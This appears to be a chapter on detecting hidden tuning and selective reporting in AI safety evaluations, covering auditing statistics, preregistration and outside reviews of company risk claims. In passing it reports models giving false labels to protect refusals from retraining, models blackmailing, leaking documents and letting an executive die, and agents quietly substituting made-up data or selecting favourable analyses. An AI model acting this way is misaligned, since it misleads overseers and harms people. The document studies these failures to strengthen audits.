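A judge model's errors can also depend on what it is told about how its labels will be used. Lynch and colleagues gave several models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt added that the developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave the wrong label 82.2 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4 per cent of the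 time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage compliance, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3 per cent.

The researchers' settings also affected these figures. They first measured an error rate of 50.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, because a limit on the length of its reasoning cut off some runs before it could give a label. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rates of all the Claude judges to between 6.7 and 23.3 per cent, although several then often gave no valid label. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and the other judges might have made more errors on a different set.

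### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Each of these studies varied a few choices at a time. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, combined many in one simulation. It tested whether language models show anchoring, a well-documented human bias in which a number that people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. Vaccaro used nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for unusual answers. Together these make

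9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

For each version, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the number has no effect on the estimate and positive if the estimate moves towards the number. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores, plotted together as a specification curve, ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to more than 1.0. Researchers could have concluded that language models share the human bias, lack it or have the opposite one, depending on which version they reported.

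Testing several models would not necessarily prevent this. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, so researchers who choose after seeing the results can probably find three that agree. They could then truthfully report that the effect appeared in three models. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness. Trying another version of the experiment on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, while a psychologist has to recruit and pay people to try one. Researchers also have no test set to hold back in such cases, because the prompts they revise are the experiment.

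The full range exaggerates how arbitrary the results are. The highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy measurements would be fairly far apart even if none of the choices mattered. Some of the spread probably also comes from real differences between the models, and someone making a claim about one model cannot choose another. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

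### What each kind of claim needs

One genuine case is enough to show that a model can do something, however long the researchers searched for it, provided that they publish the prompts, the prompts don't ask for the misconduct, and the scoring is correct. Summerfield and colleagues would still want repetitions. In their example, a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made an honest mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls suggests cheating. Anthropic's blackmail results meet this standard, since several models resorted to blackmail in most of 100 runs.

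To show what caused the misconduct, researchers need to compare the scenario with a version that differs only in the suspected cause. Anthropic's controls allow this comparison for the threat and the goal conflict together, and nostalgebraist's deletion allows it for one passage in the system prompt.

The claim that misconduct is rare is much harder to support, because it has to specify which situations it covers. Researchers could draw their tests at random from a stated set of situations, as Whiteson and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning. Without that, a measured rate of zero applies only to the scenario tested. Even there, the true rate may not be zero, since a model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs will get through 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. With only 20 runs, the same is true of a model that misbehaves in 14 per cent. More runs of the same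 scenario would reduce this uncertainty, but would not show how the model behaves in other scenarios.

To claim that one model is safer than another, researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each situation. In the 2026 retests, Ministral 8B leaked documents in 98 per cent of runs and let the executive die in 16 per cent, while Gemma 3 12B leaked documents in 78 per cent and let the executive die in 85 per cent. If models faced only these two situations, Ministral would misbehave less often overall when opportunities to leak documents made up less than about 78 per cent of cases, and Gemma would when they made up more. Most people would also consider a death far worse than a leak, so the model with fewer incidents might still do more harm.

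A single safety score hides such choices. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from the four benchmarks at 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The combined score could therefore be useless or very reliable, and Gringras concludes that developers should not use such a score to decide whether to release a model.

A fair comparison also requires searching equally hard for failures in every model. Lynch and colleagues propose a fixed set of shared scenarios that favours no developer. This would stop researchers from refining the tests against one company's models, but developers could still prepare for the scenarios once they were public. Keeping some scenarios secret would help, although developers might still train on imitations of them, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects they did with its hidden puzzles.

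## How to detect hidden tuning in a safety claim

Suppose a company tries 1,000 combinations of layer, prompt and alarm threshold for its deception detector on the same 100 test cases, half of them deceptive, and reports only the best result, which is 66 correct. A single detector that only guessed would do this well less than once in a thousand attempts, so the result looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know about the other 999 combinations. But if all 1,000 were guessing independently, the best would still get about 66 right on average.

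Real combinations don't guess independently. Two neighbouring thresholds at the same layer will usually give the same answers, which leaves less room for luck. If every pair of combinations disagrees on the same share of cases, d, the best of 1,000 guessers averages about

50 + 16.2 × √(2d)

| Share of cases on which two combinations disagree | Average score of the best of 1,000 guessers |
|---|---|
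| 50% (independent) | 66% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 5% | 55% |

A score of 66 would mean nothing if the combinations were independent and quite a lot if they nearly always agreed, and a reader can't tell which is true from the score alone.

Testing the chosen combination on fresh cases removes the bias, because any luck it had on the old cases won't carry over. With only 100 fresh cases, the score would still have a standard error of 5 points, so 1,000 would be much better. The developers can use the fresh cases only once, unless a method like Thresholdout limits what they learn from the results.

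Fresh cases from the same source would not reveal environment overfitting or oracle selection, and an auditor may not be able to get any. There are seven other checks, which need different kinds of access.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the developers tried | a long search behind a single result | honest answers or complete logs |
| Move the frozen method to a new environment | dependence on one environment, or on labels users lack | the method, and new cases with known answers |
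| Vary the settings | dependence on careful tuning | the means to rerun or retrain the method |
| Draw a specification curve | dependence on choices in design or analysis | raw outputs, and sometimes new runs |
| Repeat the selection on shuffled labels | luck in choosing among settings | the data and the whole selection procedure |
| Count the bits needed to describe the method | room for test-set overfitting | a full recipe, and the test set's size and date |
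| Compare the report with a preregistration | changes made after seeing results | a dated public plan |

### Asking what the developers tried

The auditor asks how many settings the developers tried, which prompts they discarded, why they stopped, and who saw the test scores during development. For the detector, the developers tried 1,000 combinations, which is enough to remove the apparent significance. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts, raising it from 0.0009 to 0.9. That is too strict if the combinations are similar, but it shows that the score alone isn't sufficient evidence.

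Answers from memory will be incomplete, so logs are better. Cooper and colleagues define a log as everything needed to reproduce a search, including the code, the random seeds, the ranges searched and all the measurements. But a complete log of one search doesn't show whether there were others. The imaginary demon in their paper can erase some logs before presenting the rest, and a researcher who forgets a week of failed experiments has much the same effect. An auditor should also ask whether the logging was automatic and whether the developers could delete anything.

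*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs and code help an auditor find faults in research. A language model checked projects carried out by two AI systems for four kinds of fault, including selective reporting of good test results. For each fault, half the projects in the set had it. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time, and its detection rate for selective reporting rose from 32 to 67 per cent.

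The improvement is large, but the audit would still produce many false alarms. Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If 10 of 100 audited projects had a fault, the audit would raise about 35 alarms, and 27 of them would be false. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Gelman and Loken object to counting analyses because even complete logs omit those that researchers would have chosen if the data had come out differently.

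### Moving the frozen method to a new environment

An auditor who can't see how a lie detector was tuned can still test it by fixing every setting, including the layer, prompt and threshold, and running it on a different language model or a different kind of lie. This can expose both environment overfitting and oracle selection, because nobody can retune the detector with the new labels.

A failure may mean only that the method needs retuning. The auditor can check this by letting the developers retune it with the information a real user would have. If it then works, the original claim was too broad, but the method may still be worth using.

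Testing in a single new environment is not enough to detect hidden tuning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, covering 114 data sets in all. Of these data sets, 57 involved continuous movement, such as controlling a robot arm. In random subsets of ten of those 57, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about a quarter of the time, and in subsets of 25, about a tenth of the time.

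The kind of environment matters as well as the number. The recorded behaviour came from several sources, including people, scripted programs and trained agents. When Omi and colleagues ranked the algorithms separately on each source, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. So data from a new source are a harder test than more data from a familiar mixture.

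Someone other than the developers should choose the environments. Omi and colleagues searched 8,000 random subsets of data sets for ones that favored a particular algorithm. For each of three algorithms, they found a selection of 10 to 12 data sets on which it clearly ranked first. The paper that introduced one of these algorithms used 12 data sets for this kind of task, so a hand-picked selection need not look unusually small.

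New environments can also share the feature the method depends on, as new CoinRun levels did when the coin was always at the right-hand end. This is hard to avoid when testing a deception detector, because people arranged most of the labelled cases of deception.

### Varying the settings

If a result depends on careful tuning, changing the settings should damage it. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a number:

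sensitivity = average score when tuned separately for each environment − average score of the best single setting

Suppose setting A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, setting B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and setting C scores 0.7 in both. Tuning for each environment means using A in the first and B in the second, for an average of 0.85. The best single setting is C, with an average of 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.15, which a user would lose by not retuning.

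Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Packer and colleagues also tested, and to six variants of it. The variants rescale some of the quantities PPO works with, and the inventors of some variants had said that this makes tuning easier. The researchers ran each algorithm 200 times with each of 625 combinations of four settings in each of five simulated robot tasks, over 4.3 million runs in total. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity.

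Three variants raised the tuned score, but two of them raised the sensitivity by more. The best single setting's score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it must have fallen for those two. A researcher comparing tuned scores would have called both variants improvements, but a user who had to pick one setting for all five tasks would have done better with plain PPO.

The same paper also counts how many settings someone has to tune for each task to get 95 per cent of the best tuned score. Some variants gained almost nothing from tuning a fourth setting, while others kept improving with every setting tuned. The count helps an auditor judge how much work a user would have to do, since two methods can be equally sensitive overall even if one needs a single adjustment and the other needs several that interact.

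Repeating an experiment with new random seeds, as many papers do, is a poor substitute for repeating it with different settings. Omi and colleagues found that changing the settings caused more variation than changing the seed in 92 per cent of their pairs of algorithm and data set, and in 83 per cent after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter relatively more once the settings are good.

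An auditor has to read sensitivity together with the score, because sensitivity alone can be misleading. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could lower it by adding easy environments in which every setting works. It can also be low because a method fails whatever the setting. The invented robot gets one success out of two whether λ is tuned separately for the hallway and the storeroom or left at 1, so its sensitivity is zero.

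The computation needed to check for hidden tuning varies widely. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU hours, but varying a detector's threshold takes almost no computation if the developers saved its scores. A detector that reaches 66 per cent at layer 20 but about 50 per cent at layers 19 and 21 would deserve suspicion.

### Drawing a specification curve

Sensitivity tests usually vary the method's own settings. A specification curve also varies the choices researchers made in testing it, such as how they worded the questions, scored the answers and handled refusals. The auditor lists the reasonable options for each choice, calculates the result for every combination and plots the results from lowest to highest. If only a few combinations support the claim, the published one may have been a lucky or convenient choice.

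The idea comes from psychology, where researchers call the full set of combinations a multiverse. Bell and colleagues describe how Steegen and colleagues used it to recheck a claim that women's menstrual cycles and relationship status affect their political preferences. The effect depended heavily on how the analyst defined "single".

Anyone with the raw outputs can vary the analysis choices without new runs, but every new prompt needs a new run. Bell and colleagues need fewer runs because they test a small sample of combinations and fit a statistical model that predicts the rest. They choose each new batch of runs to reduce the model's overall uncertainty as much as possible. In their comparison of optimizers, they needed only 96 combinations.

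They also explain that logs from ordinary tuning are a poor basis for a curve, because tuning programs concentrate on settings that already look good and try too few others. They compared two searches for good settings of a tumour classifier, each with the same number of trials. The search for the best score suggested one small region of good settings. The search designed to explore found that this region was part of a long plateau, on which almost any value of one setting worked if the other changed with it.

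A specification curve's main weakness is that it covers only choices that someone has listed. Gringras, whose study of safety benchmarks is unusually careful about this, listed 29 choices that could have affected the results. The main curve varied three of them, in 18 combinations, and a broader one varied nine, in 384. With only two options for each choice, all 29 would produce more than 500 million combinations.

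Readers can also easily overestimate how much evidence a curve contains. If the detector's 1,000 combinations were independent guessers, a plot of their scores would run from about 34 to 66 per cent, centred on 50, and readers would see that the company had reported the top end. But if the combinations disagreed on only 5 per cent of cases, their scores would move together, and chance alone would typically shift the whole curve up or down by nearly 5 points. Nearly all 1,000 could then score above 50 per cent even if none could detect deception.

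### Repeating the selection on shuffled labels

An auditor can measure this shared luck directly. The auditor randomly shuffles the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the 100 cases, leaves everything else unchanged, and repeats the entire selection, trying all 1,000 combinations and keeping the best. Because the shuffled labels are random, the winning score is pure luck. After a few hundred shuffles, the auditor knows the range of winning scores that luck alone produces.

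If the combinations were independent, about 59 per cent of the shuffles would produce a winner with at least 66, and the company's result would be worthless as evidence. If the combinations gave different answers on only 5 per cent of cases, only one or two shuffles in a hundred would produce a winner with at least 66, and the detector would probably be detecting something real. The auditor doesn't need to work out how similar the combinations are, because the shuffled runs use the same ones.

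A detector can beat its shuffled-label scores without having learned to detect deception, because shuffling breaks every connection between the cases and their labels, including misleading ones. On the malware data that Canavan and colleagues used, for instance, a detector that had only learned to recognise commands written by a weaker model would easily beat its shuffled scores. The test also doesn't detect environment overfitting or oracle selection.

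Testing with shuffled labels also requires a selection procedure that someone can repeat. A program that tries 1,000 combinations is easy to rerun. But if the developers read the detector's mistakes and rewrote the prompts, the auditor would have to have them repeat this for each set of shuffled labels, and they would still remember what they had learned the first time. Rerunning only the automated part would understate the size of the search.

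### Counting the bits in a method

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, propose a check that needs no history of how the test set was used. They imagine an expert referee who knew everything about the field up to when the test set was created, and then fell asleep. The referee wakes up and has to reproduce a new result. The length, in bits, of the shortest instructions that would be enough limits how much the method can have been tuned to the test set.

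The reasoning is similar to the proof behind the Ladder. There are at most 2^k sets of instructions with k bits, and the referee's way of reading them can't depend on test data that didn't exist when the referee fell asleep. So the final method is one of at most 2^k candidates that were in effect fixed in advance, however many others the researchers tried. With N test cases, the gap between the test error and the true error is at most about

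c × √(k / N)

where c is a small constant. The full version, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

true error ≤ test error + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (k + log₂(C / δ)) / N)

Here C is the longest description allowed, and p is the bound itself, so p appears on both sides of the equation and has to satisfy it.

Arora and Zhang's main example is ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 4.49 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Arora and Zhang estimate that the sleeping referee would need 426 bits of instructions. These don't have to include the network's millions of parameters, because the referee can train a new copy from random starting values. With C = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, this estimate gives a true error of at most 7.39 per cent.

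"Rip van Winkle's Razor" counts ordinary English at about one bit per character. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for the referee, since researchers knew that technique before the test set existed. "Use batch normalization" is not enough, because researchers invented that technique later and it may have become popular by doing well on this test set. The instructions therefore have to spell out its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

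These rules leave some freedom. The figure of 426 bits assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, which was probably developed before the 2012 test set existed. Without that assumption, the count is 729 bits and the bound is 8.49 per cent. Counting each English word as 10 bits instead raises that bound to 9.49 per cent. All of these bounds are far more informative than the worst-case theory, which gives no useful guarantee for a test set used in tens of thousands of papers.

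For the invented detector, ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,000 combinations from a list that existed before the test. With 100 test cases, the bound allows an error of about 22 points, so the true accuracy could be as low as 44 per cent. With 10,000 cases, it allows only 2.2 points. But if the developers wrote the winning prompt after seeing test results, the bits in its text count too. A prompt of 300 characters would add about 300 bits and raise the allowed error to about 10 points, even with 10,000 cases.

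A large allowance means only that this argument can't rule out overfitting, not that any occurred. Even a small one is no evidence about performance on cases from another source, such as the rebuilt ImageNet. The method would also be hard to use on a language model whose training text dates from after the test, since that text may contain the test questions and nobody could give it to the referee in a few hundred bits.

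### Comparing the report with a preregistration

If the developers preregistered their study, an auditor can compare the plan with the report. In a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro asks researchers to give the exact version of each model, every prompt word for word, the limits on computation and retries, and the rules for excluding refusals or malformed answers. If a language model will judge the answers, the plan should also include its version and instructions.

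Researchers who want to show that a result is robust must list all the models and prompt variants in advance and report every one. They can still adapt the experiment if they write down the rule for doing so first. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the rule is to use harder questions if accuracy in a pilot is above 90 per cent.

The template's most useful field for finding hidden tuning is probably the pilot history, where researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether any early results influenced the hypotheses. Without this field, someone could try different versions for months, register only the one that worked, and run it again. Researchers could lie about their pilot history, but Vaccaro argues that a dated record makes lying riskier, especially if they also share their raw outputs.

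Some economists have doubted that registering an experiment does much good when the experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration matters most in such cases, because cost no longer discourages anyone from trying another version. Publishing the code, which others think is enough, lets outsiders repeat the final experiment but doesn't show them the abandoned ones.

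Gringras's study shows how a registered plan helps even when the researcher departs from it. Gringras found that some registered questions meant to measure sycophancy didn't test a safety property at all. Gringras then added a different sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and reported the original questions as a control. In an unregistered study, readers might never have learned that one benchmark had replaced another. But the plan could not remove every source of bias. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, was also the main model Gringras used to build the testing software. Gringras discloses this and calls for an independent replication with software built using another model.

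### Who can see the tuning history

Most of these checks work better with material that only the developers have. In 2026 some companies began to let outsiders see more of it. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

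METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how access to unpublished material can help outsiders assess a safety claim. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew partly on such material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its review of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.

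METR's October 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

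This is a direct example of selective evidence making a safeguard look better, though there may have been good reasons for withholding the examples. The selection affected which cases the public saw, and doesn't show that anyone had tuned the monitoring to a test. To check for tuning, evaluators would need the discarded prompts, thresholds and versions. Access similar to an employee's should let them ask for these, but they can only inspect what somebody kept.

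### When AI agents run the experiments

An AI agent can try 1,000 combinations in the time a person needs to try a few. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked each for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a single test, run honestly. Some of the agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because their choice of analyses already depended on the data.

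People can also persuade an agent to tune a result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, when the staff wanted a positive result, the agent recommended techniques such as removing the data from unfavourable days. One person asked whether any valid reason could justify removing a particular date.

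The tool made the search easier to carry out, but also easier to discover, because the request was in the session record. A human analyst might have had the same thought and left no trace. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, and for exclusions made or experiments extended after someone saw the results.

Agents have another advantage for an auditor, which is that someone can reset them and run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value an agent reports. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each one. They then restart the agent on some samples where that analysis looks at least as good as it did originally, and on others where it looks worse, and record how often the agent chooses it again. From this they estimate

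λ = chance of choosing the analysis when it looks that good / overall chance of choosing it

corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value

(This λ is unrelated to the robot's penalty.) If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had tried to limit its own search. Correcting for this would raise a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis, so it showed no sign of selecting by result. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5 per cent.

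When selection involves judgement, restarting the agent is the closest one can get to repeating the whole selection process on shuffled labels. This can be slow, since an agent can take up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code takes to run. It also relies on the agent accurately describing what it did, and on the person having written the instructions without looking at the data. If someone reads the agent's results and rewrites the prompt, as Anthropic's researchers did when refining their blackmail scenarios, restarting the agent repeats only the agent's part of the search.

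An agent's log may not show that its conclusion is biased. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to look among defensible analyses for the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, so an auditor who checked only the numbers would have found little wrong. Yet one agent changed its verdict on the hypothesis, even though its share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, which could be due to chance.

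Systems that carry out whole research projects can also tune to the test set without anyone asking them to. Luo and colleagues gave two such systems sets of five candidate projects and swapped the test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that project before the swap, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Both systems also sometimes replaced the data they were given with a subset or with made-up data, and did not always say so in the finished paper. The researchers found this by reading the logs and code.

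On this evidence, agents make undisclosed search more likely, but also much easier to trace if someone keeps the records. A developer can still run twenty sessions, delete nineteen and hand over a complete log of the one that worked. Automatically storing every session where the developer can't delete it would mostly prevent this, and evaluators who already work inside a company could check that every session is stored.
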